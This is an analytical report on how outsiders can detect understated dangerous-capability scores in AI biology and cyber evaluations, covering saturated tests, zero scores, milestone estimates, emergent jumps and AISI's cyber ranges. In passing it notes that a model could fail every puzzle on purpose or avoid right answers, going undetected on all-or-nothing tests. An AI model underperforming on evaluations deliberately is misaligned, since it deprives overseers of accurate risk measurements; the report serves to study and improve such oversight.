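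VCT scores can also be hard to compare because developers may use different sets of questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the 107 text questions, out of the 279 it counts in the full test. If those are easier or harder than the rest, an outsider who compares that score with a curve fitted to full-test results could find a false shortfall or miss a real one.

SecureBio has since built harder tests. World-Class Biology has 96 open questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. SecureBio's earlier report gave a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 only 53%, so two measurements of nominally the same model differ by about six points. On all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert. Scores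 on World-Class Biology can still rise, but they will probably reach the ceiling soon.

Outsiders now have a closer comparison for biology than the general ECI. SecureBio runs a public dashboard of biology scores, partly to detect when tests saturate, and combines the scores into a Bio Capabilities Index using the ECI's method.

### The cyber record

Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, was the standard cyber test for models released over several years. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on it when allowed 30 attempts. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on 35 of the puzzles ten times each, and it solved every puzzle every time.

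On CyberGym, Anthropic reported 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6, a gain of 16 points. Epoch AI lists Opus 4.6 at 74%, citing Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, which would reduce the gain to 9 points. Epoch says Mythos Preview essentially saturates both tests.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, many people concluded that it and Anthropic's Mythos Preview were about equally good at hacking. *How good is Mythos?* called them tied on all the evaluations and pointed out that Mythos Preview was almost exactly on the trend line on CTI-REALM, an unsaturated Microsoft test. If that was right, Anthropic had exaggerated what its model could do.

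Epoch AI found two reasons for the apparent tie. First, some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. According to Epoch's list of sources, the CTI-REALM result came from this version, so the sceptics' best evidence from an unsaturated test came from a weaker model than the one released. CTI-REALM also measures defensive work, not attacks. Second, many of the tests used to compare GPT-5.5 with the released version were nearly saturated.

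The difference became visible once researchers published harder tests. ExploitBench has 41 vulnerabilities in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, and gives partial credit for up to 16 capabilities that an attacker can gain on the way to full control. Mythos Preview made large advances on this test and on ExploitGym, and it was well ahead of GPT-5.5 and the earlier trend on Epoch's combined cyber index. Epoch doesn't separate how much of the earlier confusion came from tests filling up and how much from the early version, but either would have misled someone who looked only at the scores.

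If Anthropic had played down Mythos Preview by reporting GPT-5.5's scores in place of its real ones on the nearly full tests, the residuals would have been tiny. An outsider would have needed ExploitBench or ExploitGym to notice, and neither was available when the comparison began.

CyScenarioBench, another hard test, requires models to complete an attack from beginning to end. It still had plenty of room for higher scores in June 2026, when Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 36.7%, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. All three scores come from Anthropic, but they are far enough below the ceiling for a shortfall to show.

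### What developers do when their tests are full

Anthropic wrote in its Opus 4.6 system card that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression" (quoted in *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*). In the card for Mythos Preview, it called Cybench "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities" and was considering whether to keep reporting capture-the-flag results. It also left out the biology and chemistry tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had saturated.

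For cyber, Anthropic now gives more weight to work in which the model looks for unknown vulnerabilities in real software and tries to exploit them. It also keeps adding harder tests. In September 2026 it compared Mythos 5.1 with Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the Firefox test and OSS-Fuzz, a test of vulnerability discovery.

For biology, it relies mainly on people. More than a dozen experts worked with Mythos Preview on weapons scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. In an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a task, biologists without weapons expertise wrote a procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible critical failures. Participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus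 4.6 and 5.6 for those who used Opus 4.5.

These methods measure something closer to the actual risk than a quiz does, and Anthropic has good reasons to prefer them, but their results are much harder for an outsider to predict. The trial had 10 to 12 people in each model's group, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days while the others had three. Participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, which could easily be due to chance or the shorter deadline. Nobody can fit a useful curve to three results like these, so an understated result from the next trial would be very hard to spot. Expert ratings have the further problem that a different panel might rate the same model differently.

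Outsiders also lose information when a developer drops a full test. A score of 100% on Cybench adds almost nothing to what they know about Mythos Preview, but it would be very interesting if a later model suddenly scored only 70%. Nobody would see that drop if the developer had stopped running the test.

### What a full test still shows

Saturation may be less of a problem than this suggests. Akhtar and colleagues stress that if a test is valid, saturation can mean that models have mastered the task. If a model solves every Cybench puzzle, for example, its developer can no longer argue that it is bad at capture-the-flag puzzles.

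On the imaginary 40-task test from the previous section, which had a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model needs an expected score of at least 93% to have a 5% chance of solving all 40 tasks. That corresponds to an index value of about 163, so a perfect score is strong evidence that the model's capability is at least that high, but it gives no upper limit. A perfect score is therefore useful for judging whether a model has passed a fixed level of danger, but much less useful for judging whether the developer has reported everything the model can do.

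A nearly full test can also reveal a large understatement of a model's capability. On the same test, a model with an index value of 170 should score 98%. If the developer reports 80%, that corresponds to an index value of only 157, and the 18-point residual is hard to attribute to chance. An understatement of only a few index points will go undetected.

Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a biology test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. ProtocolQA, for example, tests whether a model can find mistakes planted in published procedures. A model that does well may not be good at finding the mistakes that people make in real laboratories, and an attacker could look up the correct procedure anyway. Mythos Preview scored 81% and 94% on two long virology tasks, above the 80% that Anthropic considers notable, but the procedures that people wrote with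 its help averaged more than four critical failures.

High scores do weaken the case for leaving safeguards off. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". ASL-3 is the level in its safety framework that calls for those protections. Anthropic didn't claim that the model could definitely help someone build a weapon. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, though they didn't consider the existing tests strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons.

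## Floors: what a score of zero can and cannot show

When models solve nearly all of a test, developers often move to one so hard that their models score zero on it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results for both kinds of test. Google and a partner company had built 50 hacking challenges, 12 of them hard. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the hard ones, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, including two through unintended shortcuts. Google and the same partner had since built 13 challenges that simulate a whole attack, with several break-ins in a row. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, in results that Google called preliminary.

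Solving 11 hard challenges put the model over Google's alert threshold for cyber attack, but Google took its score of 0 out of 13 as confirmation that it was still below the critical level itself. An outsider checking this had one score near the ceiling and one on the floor, and neither would necessarily have been different if the model had been several index points stronger.

Epoch AI identifies the harder set as CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the company bases its scenarios on real incidents but builds new simulated networks for them and keeps them private. A model may have to pick a password out of a recorded meeting, or manipulate a simulated employee, and then use what it gained in the next stage. A run counts as a success only if the model completes the whole scenario. Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%.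 Seven months after Google's report, Claude models' scores ranged from 16.6% (Opus 4.8) to 36.7% (Mythos 5).

The two zeros could come from models that failed at the first step or at the last one. Irregular records how models fail, for example by planning themselves into a dead end, but the published scores don't include this.

### Guessing floors

The fitted curve needs a floor $g$ as well as the ceiling $c$, with $g$ at zero for a hacking test and about 25% for four-option questions:

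$$\text{score} = g + (c - g)\,\sigma(\alpha[C - D])$$

With $g$ = 25% and $c$ = 100%, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 62.5%, not 50%. Epoch's rescaling, which counts pure guessing as zero, has the same effect. (Models of single questions have a guessing parameter for the same reason.)

Leaving the guessing floor out of the fitted curve can hide a badly understated score. Suppose a four-option test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. Models at 130 and 140 on the index should score 26% and 34%. An ordinary logistic curve through those two points rises too slowly and predicts 51% for a model at 160, whose true expected score is 91%. If its developer reported 60%, the residual would be positive 9 points, even though the report was 31 points below the expected score.

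Guessing also adds noise. On 100 four-option questions, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of 4.3 points, or 5.8 after rescaling. About half of all guessers then score below zero, and an outsider who rounds those scores up to zero overstates the guessers' average by about 2 points. Google shuffles the answer options and asks each question several times, which reduces the noise and stops a model from gaining by favouring one letter.

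One advantage of a guessing floor is that a score can fall below it. A model that guesses at random has less than a one in a thousand chance of scoring 10% or lower on those 100 questions. If a developer reports such a score, the testers probably marked refusals as wrong answers, or the model knew enough to avoid the right answers. Scores on a hacking test can't fall below zero, so a model that fails every puzzle on purpose gets the same score as one that can't solve any.

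### What zero successes rule out

If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that still gives this a 5% chance is the upper bound at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten failures in ten attempts give an exact upper bound of 26% on the success rate (the rule gives 30%), so the model could still succeed about a quarter of the time. With 40 failures in 40 attempts, the exact bound falls to 7.2% (the rule gives 7.5%).

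The bound depends on whether the attempts were at different puzzles or repeats of the same ones. Suppose a model tries 40 puzzles ten times each and always fails. The rule gives 3/400, or 0.75%, which is a fair bound on its average success rate on those 40 puzzles. But the bound on the share of all such puzzles it could solve within ten attempts is still 7%, because the sample is still only 40 puzzles. Ten attempts at a single puzzle give no bound for other puzzles.

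Google ran between 10 and 200 attempts per challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro failed every attempt on the 13 new challenges, at least 130 in total, so its average success rate per attempt was at most about 2.3%. In Google's set-up, it was therefore very unlikely to be as good at these scenarios as Opus 4.8. The bound on the share of similar scenarios it could have solved is looser, at 21%, because the sample is only 13 scenarios. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark's 0% without the number of runs, so that score doesn't give a bound.

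The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising testers' limits on how much computation a model may use changes how difficult a task agents can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move. A thousand failures under a low limit are therefore weak evidence that the model would fail under a higher one.

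### A zero on the 40-task test

A score of zero can be weak evidence of which of two models is more capable. On the imaginary test with 40 equally hard tasks, a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 130 on the index has a 1.8% chance of solving each task and a 48% chance of scoring zero. A model at 125 has a 76% chance of scoring zero. A zero is therefore only 1.6 times as likely from the weaker model, although the two are more than four months of frontier progress apart.

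A score of zero puts an upper limit on a model's index value but no lower limit. A success rate of 7.2% corresponds to an index value of about 137, so a zero is strong evidence that the model is below that. Conversely, a perfect score on the same test shows that a model is probably above 163, but not how far above.

The same calculation gives the lowest prediction at which a zero is suspicious. If the curve predicts 7% on 40 tasks, an honestly reported model has a 5% chance of scoring zero. If the prediction is lower, a rule that flags the lowest 5% of results can't flag any report, however much the developer has understated the model's ability. Allowing for scatter between models of 8 points in the middle of the range, and less near the ends, raises the threshold to about 10%. On a test with 13 tasks, the threshold is 21% even without scatter.

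### How hard is a test that nobody passes?

All of this assumed that the outsider knew the test's difficulty. For a new test, they have to estimate it from earlier models' scores, and the estimate can be far off if those scores are all near zero. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests somewhat, because few models did well on them and most scores lay on the flat part of the curve.

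Suppose the 40-task test has a true difficulty of 150, and models at 120, 125 and 130 have all scored zero on it. The chance of three zeros is 33% at that difficulty, but it would be 98% at a difficulty of 170 and practically 100% at 200. The zeros always fit a harder test better, so only a penalty on extreme values (which Ho and colleagues used) or a prior assumption stops the estimated difficulty from rising without limit. If a model at 150 then comes out, its true expected score is 50%, but a curve with a difficulty of 170 predicts 1.8%. A developer who reported 10% would seem to have beaten expectations, even though 10% is far below the true expected score.

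When a prediction rests on only a few successes, one more can change it a lot. Suppose a model at 130 solves one task and a model at 135 solves two. The logistic curve through those scores has a difficulty of about 155 and predicts a score of 31% for the model at 150. If the model at 135 had solved a third task, perhaps by luck, the difficulty would be about 146 and the prediction would be 72%.

### Partial credit

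Testers can avoid some of this by giving credit for part of a task. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) does this, sorting its 16 capabilities into five tiers. The model has to reach the faulty code in the V8 engine, trigger the flaw, gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox (a barrier around the memory that a web page's script may use), access memory outside the sandbox, and finally take over the program. Software checks every step automatically. For example, to test whether a model can read memory, it hides a random number there and checks whether the model can report it.

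The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in at least one of three runs. The last column counts only full successes, in which the model ran code of its own choice.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Inside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
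| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the nine models have a zero in the last column, which makes Gemini 3.1 Pro look no better than Haiku 4.5. The middle columns separate them easily. The first column is useless for the opposite reason. The prompt includes the patch that fixed the flaw, so finding the faulty code is mostly a reading exercise, and every model gets full or nearly full marks. One benchmark thus contains a saturated test, a couple of usable ones and a test at its floor, and an outsider can fit a curve to whichever tier is in range. (AISI's simulated networks also give credit for each completed step.)

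Scores on the lower tiers don't reliably predict scores on the upper ones, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro got further inside the sandbox than any other publicly available model, on 16 flaws, but never got outside it. GPT-5.5 managed 13 flaws and got outside twice. A residual on the third tier is evidence about the skills that tier requires, and a developer could report those skills honestly while understating the rest.

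Some of the zeros also depend on the set-up. When Lee and Brumley added prompts during the run that urged the models to keep going or submit what they had, Kimi K2.6 rose from 0 to 3 flaws on the third tier and GPT-5.5 from 13 to 22. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs crashed. GPT-5.5 also used one flaw to run its own code when it worked through OpenAI's command-line tool instead of the standard software. A week later, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, counted two such successes on the benchmark's leaderboard for a model running in proprietary software. An exploit also gets credit only if it works in three rounds with different memory layouts, so one that works half the time will usually score nothing.

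In September 2026, less than four months after these zeros, OpenAI reported its 100% on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra.

### Milestones

Partial credit gives no information about steps the model never reaches. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) addressed this by splitting a task into milestones, starting the model at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplying the success rates. If a model passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, its estimated success rate on the whole task is 1 in 10,000. Testing the whole task directly would take 10,000 attempts on average to get one success, but 40 attempts per milestone would usually produce a few successes at each.

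Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked this on ten tasks that models could sometimes solve, so that the true success rate was measurable. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, a set of problems for AI assistants, and the models were GPT-4o and, for easier tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ran each full task and each milestone 100 times. The method worked well when a full run counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in the right order, with the true rate falling outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for just one task. When only the final answer had to be right, the method consistently underestimated the true rate, which fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks.

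The models had found other routes, and a milestone estimate covers only one sequence of steps. Højmark and colleagues had picked highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method, and they expect it to underestimate more in complex real work. A real attacker could also take a different route, so a developer can follow the milestone method in good faith and still publish an estimate that understates the risk.

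A model can also fail at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues tested two early Gemini models on a task with four milestones, and both models failed all ten attempts at each one. The researchers reported an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that a model would succeed in one complete attempt. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have given a much looser bound of about 1 in 11 at the same level of confidence. The difference comes from the assumption that the model needs a separate success at every milestone.

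Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, used the same forty zeros to calculate how many attempts an attacker could make with the chance of eventual success staying below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They counted every try at a single milestone as one attempt. If each failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the limit is 169 attempts by a simple formula and 185 by a computer-assisted proof. If the attacker keeps every milestone already passed, the limit is 10. Intruders on a real network often keep what they have gained, so 10 may be the more realistic limit.

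Even that relies on an assumption we can't check with the test: that success rates from the prepared starting points are at least as high as those in a real attack, whatever happened earlier in the attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model knows a trick that gets it past both milestones of a task, and that it can't pass either one without the trick. Multiplying the success rates for the two milestones gives a 1% chance of completing the task, but the real chance is 10%. Shared causes like this seem quite likely in hacking, where the same knowledge often helps at several stages.

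### Expert hints

For tasks that a model can't solve even in stages, Phuong and colleagues let an expert help. At each step the model produces several possible continuations, ranked by how probable it finds them, and the expert picks the first one that looks like progress. If the expert picks the $i$-th option, they estimate the probability that the model would have taken that step alone as $1/(i(i+1))$. This is 1/2 for the first option, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third, and the probabilities for all possible positions add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities for each step gives the estimated chance of success without help.

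The first option never counts for more than 1/2, so if a task has ten steps and the model's first suggestion is right every time, the estimate is only 1 in 1,024, although the model hardly needed the expert. On the ten tasks from the milestone experiment, Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were consistently too low and only weakly related to the true success rates. They consider the method unreliable for safety decisions. It also takes a lot of the expert's time, because the expert has to read several continuations at every step.

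Counting hints may still give a rough measure of progress, since a model that needs one hint in a long attack is probably closer to doing it alone than a model that needs ten. But an outsider could use hint counts as a check only if every model received the same expert help, which developers are unlikely to coordinate.

### Many attempts

The most direct way to measure a small success rate is to make more attempts. On the 40-task test, a model at 130 solves 0.7 tasks on average with one attempt at each, and a model at 125 solves 0.3. With 100 attempts at each task, they would have about 72 and 27 successes, making them easy to tell apart. Hu and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to predict the abilities of larger language models. They kept sampling from a small model until it succeeded, so that even a tiny success rate was measured as above zero, and then extrapolated from those measurements.

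Running many attempts works best for tasks like short programming problems, where an attempt costs almost nothing. Lee and Brumley give an average cost of $204 for one run of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so 100 runs on each of the 41 flaws would cost more than $800,000. The attempts also have to differ. If a model keeps missing the same necessary technique, further runs will probably fail too.

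Many developers run repeated attempts but publish only whether any of them succeeded, which can raise a score above zero without any change in the model. If a model solves a challenge 1% of the time, the challenge has a 10% chance of counting as solved after 10 attempts and an 87% chance after 200, the two ends of Google's range. An outsider who fits a curve to such scores needs to know how many attempts each model had, or extra attempts will look like extra capability. Publishing the number of successes per challenge would avoid the problem and require no extra testing.

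Jones and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from rare events to even rarer ones. They estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each of many prompts, and measured how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of prompts. They used this trend to predict the highest probability among the far larger number of prompts that users would send after release. The method assumes that the trend continues, and it needs the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer, which outsiders often can't get. It is also hard to apply to a cyber attack with dozens of steps, because such an attack can succeed in so many ways that no single answer represents success.

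## Jumps: sudden rises and whether they are real

A score can rise from the floor with little warning. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at a simulated network attack called Zero Energy. A later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every attempt it completed. An outsider predicting that result from earlier scores would have had only zeros as data.

A test score can jump while capability grows at its usual pace, if the score is passing through the steep part of its curve. A scoring rule that gives credit only when every step of a long task succeeds can also cause a jump. Or the model's capability may really have risen above the trend.

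### Steady progress on a steep curve

On the imaginary 40-task test, with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, the logistic curve predicts scores of 2%, 5% and 12% for models at 130, 135 and 140 on the index. If the next model is at 152, the curve predicts 60%. A score of 60% would therefore fit the curve, but it would look like a jump because extending the latest rise in a straight line predicts only 29%. The rise from 140 to 152 on the index is about ten months of ordinary progress at the frontier.

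An outsider can recognise this case from the model's other results. If its general index and its scores on tests with shallower curves are all on trend, nothing unusual has happened to its capability.

### When every step has to succeed

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the model gets past each with probability $p$, and the steps are independent. Its chance of completing the task is $p^n$. If a run ends at the first failure, the average number of completed steps is $p(1-p^n)/(1-p)$. For a task with 32 steps:

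| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |

If the reliability of a step follows a logistic curve with a slope of 0.1, the rows are 7 to 10 index points apart, or six to eight months. With ten attempts per model, the first two models would probably score zero. The third would succeed about twice and the fourth about five times.

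The rule delays the rise more than it steepens it. Differentiating $p^n$ gives

$$\frac{d(p^n)}{dC} = n\,\alpha\,p^n(1-p)$$

For 32 steps, the slope peaks at about $0.36\alpha$, when each step is 97% reliable. A single step's slope peaks at $0.25\alpha$, so the whole task's curve at its steepest is only about one and a half times as steep as a single step's. But the whole task's curve rises only when the individual steps have almost reached their ceiling.

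Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds makes the rise much steeper. OpenAI has 15 internal cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to attack), and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports only whether the model solved each one at least once in 16 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of solving the 32-step task at least once in 16 attempts is 1% at a per-step reliability of 80%, 43% at 90% and 97% at 95%.

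### Where independence fails

The steps in a real task aren't equally hard. If a model is 99.9% reliable on 31 steps and 20% reliable on one, its average reliability is 97.4%, which would give it a 43% chance of completing the task if it were equally reliable on every step. Its actual chance is 19%. If the model then learns the one technique it was missing, its success rate could rise to 97% almost at once, while its average reliability per step would hardly change.

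A model that succeeds at one step can also be more likely to succeed at the others, for example because it picked a good plan at the start. Suppose each step is 99.9% reliable in half of a model's runs and 90% reliable in the other half. The average reliability is about 95%, for which the table gives a 19% chance of completing the task, but the model completes it about half the time.

The opposite happens when connecting the steps is the hard part. Irregular finds that models often do well on single tasks such as network analysis but fail when they have to order the tasks or deal with their own errors. Multiplying success rates from separate tests would overestimate such a model.

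Recovery from mistakes probably makes the biggest difference. If a model has an 80% chance at each step and can retry once, its reliability per step rises to 96% and its chance of completing all 32 steps from 0.1% to 27%. With a second retry, the chance is 77%. (This assumes that a failed try does no lasting damage and that the tries are independent.)

Retries use up tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and testers usually limit how many a model can use. According to AISI, a higher limit rarely helped older models, which lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from failures. Since November 2025, frontier models have made good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens. A jump in the score on a test with many steps can therefore come from better recovery or a higher limit, without any new hacking skill.

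### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about whether jumps were real even when language models were much weaker. In the 2022 paper *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters. The paper argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

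In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the metric creates the jump. An arithmetic answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting each digit right. When they measured how many characters of the answer were wrong, the same models improved smoothly. Larger sets of questions also showed that small models did better than chance. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics, one that required an exact match and one that gave full credit for ranking the right option first. They also produced "emergence" on purpose in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

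Wei answered in a blog post that people often want the exact answer. If the sum is 38, an answer of 37 is no use to them. Du and colleagues raised a different objection in 2024, after plotting test scores against models' pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even when scored with smooth metrics. So the choice of metric explains many of the early examples, but probably not all.

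Schaeffer and several new co-authors later found another reason that scores are hard to predict. The score on a multiple-choice question depends on the probability the model gives the wrong options as well as the right one, so the score may not grow predictably even if the probability of the right answer does.

Wei's point about exact answers is stronger for cyber attacks than for arithmetic, because an attack that stops one step short may do little harm. But the smoother metric is better for predicting the next score, and outsiders can use it only if the developer publishes it. A developer that counts partial progress internally but reports only full successes can see a rise coming long before anyone else.

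### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber ranges provide both kinds of number. The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps before it can extract data from a protected database. The steps include stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse-engineering programs. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and scores progress through them.

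In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions of the range, in 3 of the model's 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The range had no active defenders, and setting off alarms had no consequences.

Two later evaluations added open-weight models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the range once. The last column of the table shows how many completions each model's average would imply if the steps were independent and equally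 hard and every run ended at the first failure.

| Model | Average steps | Completions in 10 attempts | Expected completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version tested) | 22 | 3 | 4.6 |

The four models should have completed about ten runs between them but completed only four. If the assumptions held, a result that low would occur only about 1% of the time. The most likely explanation is that some of the later steps are much harder than the rest, as GLM-5.2's stall suggests. AISI warns that its data can't show whether a model stalls because one step is too difficult or because it can't sustain a long operation. Either way, the simple formula isn't a reliable way for an outsider to calculate completions from average steps.

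Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it at first because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so its score of zero was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial controls.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it 3 times. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, where every other model had scored 0 of 10.

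Ten attempts per version is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at Cooling Tower, and 3 of their 20 attempts succeeded, there would be about a 10% chance that all three successes came from the newer one. The evidence for a real difference is stronger because the newer version also did better on The Last Ones and on other tests.

Epoch AI couldn't use the Cooling Tower result in its cyber index because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps. The best public estimate of the jump's size therefore left out the most striking result on the range.

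### A trend that AISI had to revise

AISI also tracks cyber progress with time horizons. It estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each task in a set of narrower hacking exercises, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of frontier models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had changed the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow nearly threefold at the slower pace and nearly sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

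The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single earlier model is left out, so one unusual model can't explain the revision. Other data also show fast growth. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019.

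The two models beat the trend, but it is harder to say by how much, because their scores on AISI's longest tasks were close to the maximum. Only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears, because newer models gain more from a larger budget. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. At the frontier, the larger budget raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, which equals about 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months. An outsider who compared an old score from a small budget with a new one from a large budget would see a jump even if the model were the same. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens,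 so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported no completions.

### How far ahead of the trend was Mythos Preview?

A combined cyber index gives a better estimate of the jump's size because it draws on several tests that still had room for higher scores. On Epoch's Cyber ECI, the released version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

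At 14 index points a year, 7 months equals about 8 points and 3 months about 3.5. The earlier version was about level with GPT-5.5, so the two checkpoints may have been about 4 months of progress apart. That estimate is rough because the intervals are wide.

A lot of the model's gain came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench. SCONE-Bench is Anthropic's collection of 405 smart contracts (programs that control money on a blockchain) that people had attacked in the past. All-or-nothing scoring can't easily explain the whole gain, because only ExploitGym and SCONE-Bench use it. Epoch scored ExploitBench by the share of capabilities reached and the ranges by the average number of steps completed. A rise on all four is good evidence that the model had become unusually good at writing exploits.

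The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. A jump in one cyber skill may therefore be real without extending to another.

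### Later jumps

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra and compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on the long attacks of CyScenarioBench rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. The gains on separate tasks were much smaller: from 94% to 100% in attacks on networks, from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 51% to 52% in evading detection.

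That is roughly what we would expect if a task's success rate is the product of its steps' success rates. On a chain of ten equally hard, independent steps, success rises from 27% to 59% when each step's reliability rises from about 88% to 95%. Scores on the tasks near their ceiling may also understate the improvement.

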